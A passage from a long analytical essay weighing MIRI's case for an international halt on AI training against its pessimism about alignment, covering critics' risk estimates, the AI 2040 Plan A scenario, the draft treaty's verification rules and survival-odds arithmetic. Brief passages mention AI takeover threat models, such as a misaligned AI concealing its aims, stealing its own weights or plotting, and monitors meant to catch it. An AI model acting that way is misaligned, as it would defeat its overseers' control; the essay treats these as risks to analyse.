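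The difference in audience is a better explanation. Bourgon wrote that he assumed his readers already knew MIRI and its subject, whereas the supplement is for anyone who has read a popular book. MIRI's staff are also careful when they address specialists. In his talk on the treaty, Scher said that governments had done comparable things before "to some extent", and that this did not mean everything would be fine. The pattern has exceptions, though, since Bourgon has told podcast listeners and Canadian members of parliament that the political will is missing.

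"Doable" may also mean only that people could succeed if they tried hard enough. On another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say there is a question of whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, and describe a halt as "not unrealistic" if they do. Together, the two pages make a reasonable claim. But on the page about whether the situation is hopeless, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the encouragement without the condition, then immediately invite readers to help "rouse the world to action".

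MIRI set itself a strict standard when it wrote in its communications strategy, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." It also planned a detailed online reference for nuance that would not fit in a short popular book. The supplement is that kind of reference, so it was the natural place to repeat that success was unlikely, if MIRI still thought so. The omission falls short of MIRI's standard, but it is not good evidence of deceit, because the 2024 estimate was public and Bourgon has continued to talk openly about the lack of political will.

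Bourgon has suggested another reason for hopeful language. At the end of his interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that a halt becomes less possible the more people call it impossible, and more likely when they talk about it as hard but possible. He has a point, because countries are more willing to hold back when they expect their rivals to do the same. In Grace's model, a government that puts the risk in the middle range should do whatever its rival does, so a belief that nobody will cooperate can be enough to prevent cooperation.

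But if hopeful talk makes a treaty more likely, a reader cannot tell whether the word "doable" in MIRI's statements is an estimate or an attempt to improve the odds. MIRI could avoid the confusion by saying, for example, that a treaty will probably fail but is more likely to succeed if people join in.

Discouraging talk can also harm alignment research. Landfish reported talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update complained that by appearing to give up, MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. MIRI seems willing to accept this harm to alignment research, while Bourgon warns people not to harm the prospects of a treaty in the same way.

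One reply to the complaint was that you should do what you think works and not encourage others to try something you think doesn't. This is sensible, but it applies to treaties as well. MIRI could add that a treaty depends on people's decisions, so expectations affect it directly, whereas alignment also requires a discovery that enthusiasm can't guarantee. This difference justifies a warmer tone about treaties, but it doesn't justify leaving out the odds of success.

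### How to tell the versions apart

The most useful evidence would be a numerical estimate of a treaty's chance of success. The research leadership's estimate in *The Problem* applies only if governments fail to respond soon and aggressively, so it does not show how likely they think such a response is. Bourgon's figures are also hard to use. He does not say whether his 75 per cent chance of disaster already allows for the possibility of a treaty. If it does, a treaty can have at most a 25 per cent chance of saving us.

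A published estimate of 5 per cent for the treaty's chances would show that MIRI was openly pursuing a last resort. An estimate of 40 per cent would mean that MIRI no longer saw the treaty as a desperate measure, and outsiders could ask what had changed since 2024. Private estimates well below what MIRI's public language suggests would be evidence that it was presenting a last resort as a promising plan. Estimates that kept rising without any news to justify them might be a sign of wishful thinking.

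Knowing what would make MIRI give up on treaty advocacy would also help. A doctor who considers a drug promising should be able to say how many months without improvement would change her mind, but if she prescribes it as a last resort, she can reasonably continue until something better turns up. MIRI gave up on its 2017 research programme after about three years. When it announced its new leadership in October 2023, it said that technical research would not be its top priority "at least for the foreseeable future", without saying what might change that. In the communications strategy, it promised to adjust as it learned, but again named no condition.

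In the discussion of the 2024 update, a participant who defended MIRI's strategy wrote that if AI were easy to use for limited tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop others from destroying the world. In that case, the participant would not reduce that plan's chance of success at all to make an agreement between governments more likely. Someone who treats the treaty as a last resort should reason this way, since they would drop it as soon as another plan looked better, however the diplomacy was going.

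A person thinking clearly about a last resort keeps comparing it with the alternatives, because a small change in the estimates can change which option is best. If alignment had a 1 per cent chance of success and a treaty had 3 per cent, news that raised alignment's chance to 4 per cent would reverse the ranking. MIRI seems to have made a real comparison before 2023, during two years spent looking for more promising plans.

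MIRI's governance researchers have since compared several political futures, which is different from comparing a halt with alignment research. Some readers of the 2024 update asked why MIRI did not invest in human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. One reply was that MIRI would probably do better to encourage others to work on it. That may be right, since biology is not MIRI's speciality, but neither the update nor the communications strategy estimates how much another million dollars would achieve if spent on pursuing a halt, on enhancement or on alignment research.

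## The view that MIRI's error is overconfidence, not inconsistency

Turning to a treaty as a last resort makes sense only if the other options are nearly hopeless, and several people who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence doubt that alignment is nearly hopeless. They think MIRI's estimates are too extreme, but they do not accuse it of giving the treaty an easier test than alignment. Most of them still want governments to slow or stop AI.

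### Wrong in opposite directions

Wei Dai made this criticism in the comments on MIRI's 2024 update. In 2011 he had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they were old enough to do the research. This plan was very similar to the one Yudkowsky and Soares now favour, and he repeated it in the discussion of a later post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He said MIRI disagreed mainly because it was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. In 2024 he thought MIRI was "probably overconfident again", this time about how hard alignment is.

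There is some evidence that MIRI was overconfident. A commenter on the later post quoted a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed much confidence that building one was easier than enhancing people, and that MIRI abandoned its research when it saw that the research wasn't working, as a careful group should.

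MIRI's past overconfidence doesn't make it wrong now. A farmer who expected to find water in a week and has found none after a year knows more than he did when he started. But he goes too far if he concludes there is no water anywhere in the county, because he has dug in only one field.

Wei Dai put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about one half. He gave about the same chance of doom if alignment succeeds, since people might misuse the power it gave them. If every failure of alignment leads to doom, the two figures combine to 75 per cent. His "doom" includes extinction and any other future that loses most of its potential value. He considered these odds more than enough to justify something like a pause.

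So the case for a halt does not require alignment to be nearly hopeless. A halt might even help alignment more if the problem is only moderately hard. The table uses invented figures for the chance that researchers succeed, with and without 20 extra years.

| How hard alignment is | Chance without a halt | Chance after a 20-year halt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 80% | 30 |
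| Very hard | 5% | 40% | 35 |
| Beyond today's researchers | 1% | 2% | 1 |

Yudkowsky's view belongs in the bottom row because he thinks people must first become more intelligent. For him, a halt is valuable almost entirely because it gives time for enhancement. Someone who thinks alignment is merely very hard has a simpler reason to want a halt.

Wei Dai also worried that if MIRI told the whole world that alignment was out of reach and researchers then made real progress, the public might stop listening to anyone who had called for a pause, including people who had given more moderate reasons. Another participant thought MIRI should say what it believed regardless, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it proved wrong. That is fair to MIRI, but it doesn't protect other advocates of a pause from losing the public's trust.

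### Sudden breakthroughs

The commenter who compared alignment researchers to physicists looking for the ether also thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because great conceptual advances often surprise everyone. Newton, Darwin and Einstein each seemed to be working on something odd by himself until he published work that made sense of it. If alignment is like this, the field's bleak state today is weak evidence of where it will be in a decade.

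Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of success after 20 years of failure. If every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely at the start, the rule gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one success in the next ten years. This is too generous for a hard problem, since the same rule would have given even odds of success in the first year. But it shows that 20 years of failure do not by themselves bring the chance down to 1 per cent. Anyone who puts it that low needs other reasons, and MIRI's main one is that a method has to work on the first critical try.

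The examples come from a biased sample, because we remember the scientists whose strange ideas succeeded. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in 2008 about histories of political movements. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of relativity, but according to the commenter they did not accept the final step even after Einstein had published it. Physicists could wait for the rest of the field to accept the theory. With a superintelligence on the way, a correct solution that the experts rejected for ten years might be accepted too late.

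The commenter wanted more people to work on alignment from different starting assumptions, and feared that the growing push towards policy would discourage them. The two sides would still disagree about what the next researcher should work on even if they agreed that a halt was desirable.

### What MIRI's critics think of the odds

Kraus says the book's argument depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

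Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small errors can be fatal. They also cite evolution as evidence that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another. Kraus replies that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it, test the results and make changes. He also thinks near-future AI systems may be clever enough to help with alignment research but tame enough not to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones.

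On the second, Kraus suggests that cheap language models could read a more powerful AI's memory and messages for signs of a plot, and that laboratories could make it harder for the AI to steal its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On the third, he finds the book's story of an AI takeover hard to believe, because the company that builds the AI does no real safety testing and nobody suspects the AI when it starts a plague that lasts for years. He also asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one able to kill everyone. If ability rises gradually, methods that work on each generation may help with the next.

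Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If doom required the worst answer to all three questions, and the answers were independent, Yudkowsky would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each would put the risk at 51 per cent, which is close to Wei Dai's figure for alignment failure. The answers are not independent, because an AI that is very hard to align may also be very good at hiding its misalignment. This would raise the risk, but someone who is pessimistic about every step could still be far from certain of doom.

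Kraus thinks governments should still be concerned, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. He thinks measures less drastic than a treaty could also help, particularly if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

The philosopher Will MacAskill seems to hold a similar view. In a passage that appears to be his, reproduced in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high, but not extremely high. He would have agreed if the book had said only that the risk was worrying, and would have argued mostly about details if it had called stopping or slowing AI one good strategy among many. He objects to the book's near-certainty and to its demand that everything depend on a shutdown.

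Estimates among people who worry about AI were far apart well before the book appeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander collected several:

- MacAskill: 3 per cent
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher: 10 to 20 per cent
- the average person working on alignment: about 30 per cent
- Alexander himself: about 33 per cent
- the forecaster Eli Lifland: 35 per cent
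- Yudkowsky: apparently above 90 per cent

Alexander warned that the list made Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was. The figures are old, and MacAskill has either become more worried since or considers 3 per cent high. But the figures still show that Yudkowsky's confidence is unusual even among people who take the danger seriously, many of whom have read his arguments. The older post *Success without dignity* goes further, arguing against Yudkowsky that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover even if the groups working on the problem never grow.

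### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". Lifland is one of its six named authors, according to a forum thread on *AI 2040*. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

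*A Short Summary of AI 2040* and a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, set out what this would involve:

1. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The world pauses all new training runs. Inspectors probably enforce this by checking that data centres only run existing models.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules, which require the leading companies to publish their algorithms.
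4. Around 2035, when AIs match the best human experts at almost every task, governments stop nearly all further increases in ability.
5. Around 2040, people hand control to AIs that they are fairly sure have their interests at heart.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that each government would regulate its own companies while the others verified that it did. The rules would prohibit a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AIs automate AI research and progress suddenly accelerates. Under Plan A's version of the rules, described in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, almost all research would be public, but the finished models' weights would stay inside the data centres.

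During the supervised years, a company that wanted to go further would need a safety case, an argument with evidence that its system is safe enough for what the company plans to do. A passage from Plan A, quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, shows how making that case could become difficult. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning on the job, which would be worth a lot of money. But existing safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, so they would no longer hold if the model could gain new abilities afterwards. The critic who quotes the passage complains that Plan A proposes no procedures for settling conflicts between governments over what the deal prohibits.

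MIRI's halt forbids training above a fixed limit, however good a company's safety case is, whereas Plan A lets regulators approve more powerful systems along the way. Both plans would eventually allow superintelligence, since Scher and colleagues also intend their agreement to last only until somebody can develop it safely. They differ over what researchers should do in the meantime. Under Plan A, researchers would spend years working with AIs of roughly human ability. One of the plan's authors, replying to a critic in a discussion of *AI 2040*, hopes this will give them time to solve some of the remaining problems. MIRI would instead keep AI weaker and wait for more intelligent humans.

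If MIRI is right that an AI able to do the hard part of alignment research is already too dangerous, researchers following Plan A would be studying an AI that would kill them. If MIRI is wrong, the halt would deprive researchers of their best tools and subjects. Kokotajlo's side can also argue that inspectors can't find every secret project, so the longer a pause lasts, the greater the danger of defection. That is a good argument against waiting several decades, but Plan A would also publish the algorithms, which would give a secret project a better start.

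Plan A's supporters rely on both coordination and alignment. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that nobody will have that time at the present pace. He calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of. Unlike MIRI, he gives numbers for both parts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he puts the chance of governments adopting Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe even if they do at about 15 per cent. The first figure is not very firm, since Lawfare reports that he has already changed his mind once about how likely adoption is.

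The table compares the plans. The first row takes a value from within Kokotajlo's range for adoption, and the other two rows are invented.

| Plan | Chance that governments adopt it | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if they do | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with Kokotajlo's view of alignment | 10% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Plan A, if alignment is much harder | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A halt | 5% | 60% | 3% |

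Plan A is better than the halt in the first case and worse in the second, although the politics are the same in both. Overconfidence about alignment could therefore lead MIRI to support the wrong treaty, even if MIRI is right that the world needs one.

Governments might also be more willing to accept Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers", and he thinks economic output could double every year even during the slowdown. A government that expects to grow rich under a deal has less reason to refuse it. But the richer AI companies become, the harder they will press regulators to accept a weak safety case. Regulators would have to judge safety cases repeatedly under Plan A, and MIRI does not trust institutions to make that kind of judgement even once.

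### The view that both routes fail

Some people are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about alignment and more pessimistic than MIRI about governments. One of them, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replied to Wei Dai's later post in a comment he called about 75 per cent honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy. He thinks building a superintelligence takes good ideas and little computing power, and that people are already making progress on the ideas. He would try to delay it, but he expects someone to build it eventually, after which everyone will probably die. He expects an international project would do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010, and probably much worse.

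He also argues against the off-ramp. Most geniuses alive today have not worked on making AI safe, and he thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. Producing more geniuses would then speed up both kinds of work and bring disaster sooner. Choosing embryos for good judgement as well as intelligence might help, but he sees no reason to expect parents to prefer children who would reduce the danger to those who would grow up to run AI companies.

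His argument about computing power is strong over several decades, as algorithms improve, but weaker while the leading systems still need data centres too large to hide. His argument about geniuses assumes they can choose to work on frontier AI. During a halt that work would be illegal, so more of them might turn to alignment.

MIRI's own statement of January 2024 was close to this view. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, written by an outside observer, interprets MIRI's position in much the same way. On this reading, MIRI thinks doom is about 99 per cent likely and is trying to shut AI down, knowing that this probably won't work.

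### Which views remove the puzzle

If both routes are nearly hopeless, there is no difference between the two verdicts to explain. Byrnes's position is consistent in this way, but it leaves people with little to do except delay.

On Wei Dai's and MacAskill's views, the case for a pause doesn't require the gap, because a person can want a pause at a risk of one half, or even much less, without first deciding that alignment will fail. But this doesn't explain how MIRI became so sure about alignment, or why it would be less prone to the same mistake about politics. Overconfidence would amount to a single standard, though a bad one, only if it distorted both estimates to a similar degree, but MIRI's language about a treaty became more hopeful while its verdict on alignment stayed grim.

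The argument from sudden breakthroughs makes the charge of a double standard harder to answer. MIRI expects an event or a good argument to quickly change the minds of leaders who paid little attention for years. Science can surprise people too, and MIRI acknowledged in the 2024 update that a breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction. But it gave this possibility little weight, so it needs a reason to expect more from surprises in politics. Its best reason is again that a convinced leader can act at once, whereas a new theory of alignment has to survive the first critical try.

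Plan A's supporters avoid the puzzle because they judge alignment and coordination under the same favourable condition, a deal that governments keep. The plan's difficulty is that regulators would have to recognise a bad safety case under pressure from companies with fortunes at stake. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe is credible only if they usually can.

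## What a halt has to achieve before it counts as success

Kokotajlo gives one figure for the chance that governments adopt his plan and another for the chance of catastrophe if they do. MIRI has published neither figure for the halt, and most of its hopeful remarks concern whether leaders will want a treaty and be able to enforce it. But it judges alignment by whether anyone survives. By that standard, if every country signs a treaty but the halt breaks down after twelve years and somebody builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, the treaty has failed as completely as an alignment method that stops working on the first critical try.

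A halt therefore succeeds only if governments adopt it and keep it going for long enough, and people use the time to make superintelligence safe. In his talk on the treaty, Scher said he likes to ask whether a proposal prevents the thing people are worried about and whether countries can verify it. These are good tests of whether a halt would hold, but a treaty could pass both and still end without any progress toward safe superintelligence.

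### The draft agreement

The most detailed plan for the halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its fifteen articles in plain language. In MIRI's earlier draft, a council of 15 countries would have supervised a new international agency. The council would now begin with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and check training runs day to day, but either country could veto its decisions.

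The draft starts with the United States and China because they lead the world in AI and neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two governments would therefore have to recruit or restrain the others. Members could own AI chips and keep running existing AI systems under supervision. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries don't join, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

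The limits on training are unchanged, with a ban above 10^24 operations (10^23 for further training of an existing AI) and supervision from 10^22. For comparison, OpenAI used more than 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that level. Supervision would be stricter than in the earlier draft, where the agency's silence could count as approval. A developer would now need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

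To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would also give the technical body a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic would help show whether the chips were training a new AI or running an existing one. If nobody could tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

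Governments would also restrict work on better AI chips and research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Specialised research, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Investigators could interview many of these people and track where they worked. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a small group working on a different approach to AI would be harder to notice.

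A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a "challenge inspection", which would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If members found a violation, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use targeted cyber or military attacks to stop the project. The other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

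### The authors' verdict on their own draft

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They add that progress in AI could weaken it, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. In their July 2026 version, they keep the same limits on training and repeat this judgment.

Part of the technical claim has outside support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that countries could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special hardware in those data centres and build another, checked by both sides, that could process sensitive information without revealing it. Until such equipment is ready, MIRI's draft relies on on-site inspectors.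 Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat.

MIRI's premise that a halt needs no discovery is not entirely right, because engineers still have to invent some of the equipment. But they can test it in real data centres and try again when it fails, so they do not face the difficulty MIRI thinks is fatal for alignment.

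A larger problem is that nobody expects governments to adopt the agreement today. In the path that MIRI suggests, the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Meanwhile, AI would keep getting cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the preparations took five years, the same AI would need 243 times less computation. To get the protection that the draft offers now, negotiators would have to make two changes:

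- They would have to lower the ban on training from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which supervision now begins.
- They would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one. By MIRI's figures, that is less computing power than most home computers have.

Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They deliberately set the present limits low, which may leave some room for delay, but nobody knows how much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that progress may also be faster than they assumed. Its rate and their rate may not measure quite the same thing, but at 60 times a year, the 243-fold fall would take about 16 months.

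The research ban is meant to slow this progress once the halt begins. If it cut progress to a sixth of its usual speed, a 30-year halt would still allow five years' worth, and the limits would need the same 243-fold reduction by the end.

MIRI's *Summary* responds to doubts about political will by saying that policies often lack it until they suddenly have it. A crisis, a near miss or a surge of popular support might prompt governments to act quickly. This has happened with some policies, but many never win enough support, and people tend to forget those. A sudden change would also have to come early enough for the draft's limits to be useful.

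### Whether a treaty has its own first critical try

A halt can survive many illegal projects if inspectors discover each one before it produces a superintelligence, because governments can then close it down and improve their inspections. If inspectors fail to discover even one in time, governments may not get another chance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

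Alignment and a halt can both fail in a way that nobody can correct. Inspectors at least get to practise and may have several chances to find the same project, but they have to stop every dangerous project for as long as the halt lasts.

How hard a halt is to enforce depends greatly on how long a secret project takes. Suppose ten groups each try one during the halt, and inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of finding any given project in each year it runs.

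| Time a project needs | Chance that a given project escapes | Chance that inspectors stop all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.7% | 76% |
| 2 years | 9% | 39% |
| 1 year | 30% | 3% |

The inspectors are equally good in every row, but they do much worse when projects are short. Better algorithms or a larger stock of chips would shorten projects. Scher and colleagues admit that letting countries keep their AI chips may leave others too little time to stop a rogue state. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, which would make the agreement harder to accept. Their choice makes the agreement more likely to be adopted but the halt less likely to hold, and someone who counted a signature as success would miss the second effect.

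Cheaters would also need skilled people. When LessWrong users discussed MIRI's reply to the objection that countries would cheat, one argued that few people know how to build frontier AI, and that social pressure and the law would keep most of them out of an illegal project. That is plausible for a criminal gang but less reassuring for a government, which could tell its scientists that the project was legal and patriotic.

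The voting rules create another weakness. The council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, each could block inspections of its own sites. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a majority of the 15 members could have ordered an inspection. The new rule is probably closer to what the two governments would accept, but it leaves each dependent on its own intelligence agencies when it suspects the other. Blocking an inspection would at least arouse suspicion, and a country with credible evidence could act without waiting for the council.

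Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it prevents one country from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. But the limits have to come down as algorithms improve, and the rule also lets either country block a reduction. Even an emergency reduction would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. If they disagreed, the old limits would stay in place and become less effective.

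### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. A critic who compared MIRI's plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the treaty and the pressure behind it some credit for this, but points out that a halt with the same record would be a disaster. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but it would not survive one superintelligence if MIRI is right.

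The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how often a determined state builds a weapon that a treaty is meant to keep from spreading. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since governments first signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That is four countries in 58 years, or about a 7 per cent chance each year. If a halt failed at the same rate, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

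This comparison is probably too harsh. None of the four built its weapons while a member of the treaty, and MIRI's coalition would also try to stop countries outside the agreement. The great powers could tolerate each new arsenal, but they would have much more reason to stop a superintelligence they expected to kill them.

The critic gives several reasons why a halt on AI might be harder to maintain than limits on nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, but MIRI would ask the United States and China to give up a technology in which they lead. Companies also expect to make fortunes from AI, so governments would have to police them and resist their lobbying. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to build a warhead.

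A complete ban also offers a larger reward for cheating than a partial limit does. If two countries agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the balance between them changes little. If both agree to keep none and one builds 800, it may dominate the other. This argument against a halt is strongest for leaders who think they could control a superintelligence, because the better the halt works, the further ahead a successful cheater would be.

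Inspections would be more sensitive too. A foreign inspector can visit a nuclear reactor without learning many other secrets, but a data centre may hold military intelligence or a company's most valuable research. The draft allows for more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, which are also the sites a rival would most want to see. Scher and colleagues concede that some countries may find this arrangement unfair.

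Inspectors in Iraq were too deferential in the 1980s and missed a nuclear weapons programme. In the 1990s, by the critic's account, they and the United States demanded so much access that Saddam Hussein refused to comply, although he no longer had an active programme. A halt could likewise break down because inspectors saw too little, or because a government that was keeping the agreement refused to let them see more.

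Someone who replied to the critic agreed that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than the nuclear ones. But they thought the obstacles could probably be overcome for a while, because each great power would want the others to comply and the treaty would only have to gain time. That is a fair defence if people can do something useful with the time.

### The off-ramp

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a halt to last forever. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that researchers would probably eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the ban. They also would not want a permanent halt, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

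Their preferred off-ramp is to use biotechnology to make human researchers much more intelligent. They describe this as the best plan they can think of that sounds as if it "maybe has a chance of working in real life". That is much more guarded than their description of preventing disaster as "genuinely doable". If success means survival, the more cautious phrase should apply to the whole plan, since a halt without an off-ramp only postpones the danger.

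Scher and colleagues suggest instead that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and experts agreed on which methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Enhanced researchers could help meet these conditions, but having them is not itself a condition. Without enhanced researchers, the plan depends on the kind of ordinary research that Yudkowsky doubted would succeed even in 30 to 50 years.

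Enhancement could take longer than that. Suppose doctors learn ten years from now how to safely produce much more intelligent children. If those children begin research at 25 and need another ten years to solve alignment, the halt has to last 45 years. Bourgon has spoken of a stopgap of perhaps 10 or 20 years, which would end when the oldest of these children was at most ten. A treatment for adults would save most of that time, if somebody could develop one.

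Yudkowsky and Soares say that the necessary technology is starting to become available, but they don't say when it would be good enough, and in 2008 Yudkowsky feared that biology would be too slow. Even if the technology came early, the new geniuses might choose to build dangerous AI, as Byrnes warned. The ban on research is meant to last until these people exist, so it would have to be strong enough to stop them from ending it.

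Some alignment research could also shorten the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that people who study present-day AI systems closely might learn how to design AI deliberately. But they expect researchers would first reach a partial understanding, enough to build much more efficient AI but not enough to align it. Governments that allowed such research would risk making the ban harder to enforce, though prohibiting it might mean a longer wait for a solution.

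Leaders may also run out of patience before anyone has solved alignment. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that thought a rival was about to succeed could decide to build it first.

### The odds of completing all three steps

We can estimate the chance that a halt saves humanity by multiplying the chance that governments adopt it, the chance that it then holds, and the chance that people use the time successfully. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 20 per cent chance of adopting the halt, that it has to last 30 years, and that it has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it lasts is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. If people then have a 50 per cent chance of using the time successfully, the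 overall chance is 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.5, or about 5.5 per cent.

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Adoption | Yearly chance of collapse | Off-ramp | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 2% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Adoption is certain | 100% | 2% | 50% | 27% |
| The halt cannot collapse | 20% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| The off-ramp is certain to work | 20% | 2% | 100% | 11% |
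| Collapse is more likely | 20% | 5% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Collapse is as frequent as new nuclear powers since 1968 | 20% | 7% | 50% | 1.1% |

Adoption has the most room for improvement, which supports MIRI's decision to concentrate on persuasion. But the overall chance of success also depends heavily on the yearly chance of collapse, which compounds over 30 years. If that yearly chance rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the overall chance of success falls by more than half. Anyone optimistic about a treaty therefore needs a reason to think governments would keep it for decades as well as sign it.

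The three chances also affect one another. Leaders frightened enough to sign would probably watch their rivals closely, so the halt might be safer in its early years than the table implies. But 30 years is more than seven American presidential terms, and later leaders might not share that fear. A longer halt would give the off-ramp more time to work, but the halt would also have more years in which to collapse. If the risk of collapse is 2 per cent a year, a 45-year halt has a 40 per cent chance of lasting.

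With the starting figures, MIRI is right to rank the halt above alignment only if alignment has less than a 5.5 per cent chance of succeeding without a halt. If the halt is more fragile, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent, or to 1 per cent at the nuclear rate. Yudkowsky would still put alignment's chance below all three figures. Most people would find a 10 per cent chance of success terrifying, but someone who gave alignment that chance would reverse the ranking.

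However, someone who thinks alignment is more likely to succeed than a treaty can still have good reason to want the treaty. In this example, people have a 50 per cent chance of survival if governments adopt the halt and it holds. Suppose that if it collapses, their chance is whatever alignment would have given them without a halt. Adopting the halt then improves their prospects as long as that chance is below 50 per cent. Even if every collapse killed everyone, an adopted halt would still give a 27 per cent chance of survival, which is better than no halt for anyone who puts the chance from alignment alone below 27 per cent.

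A person who gives alignment a 10 per cent chance should therefore think it more likely to succeed than a treaty campaign, while hoping the campaign succeeds. MIRI needs a very low estimate of alignment's chances only to support its claim that a halt is more achievable than alignment.

### Credit for a short or partial halt

The calculation counts a halt as a failure if it collapses after 29 years, which is too strict if researchers used those years well. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. A short halt should get credit for however much it improves the chance of survival. If alignment had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding without the pause and 14 per cent after it, the pause would have added four percentage points, even if every government then resumed racing.

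On Yudkowsky's view, a five-year pause would gain very little, because the enhanced researchers would not have grown up by then. It would still give everyone alive a few more years, which is worth something even if it saves nobody in the end. Alignment research deserves the same kind of credit. If a method could not control a superintelligence but kept weaker AIs from causing a disaster for five years, it would have gained as much time as the pause.

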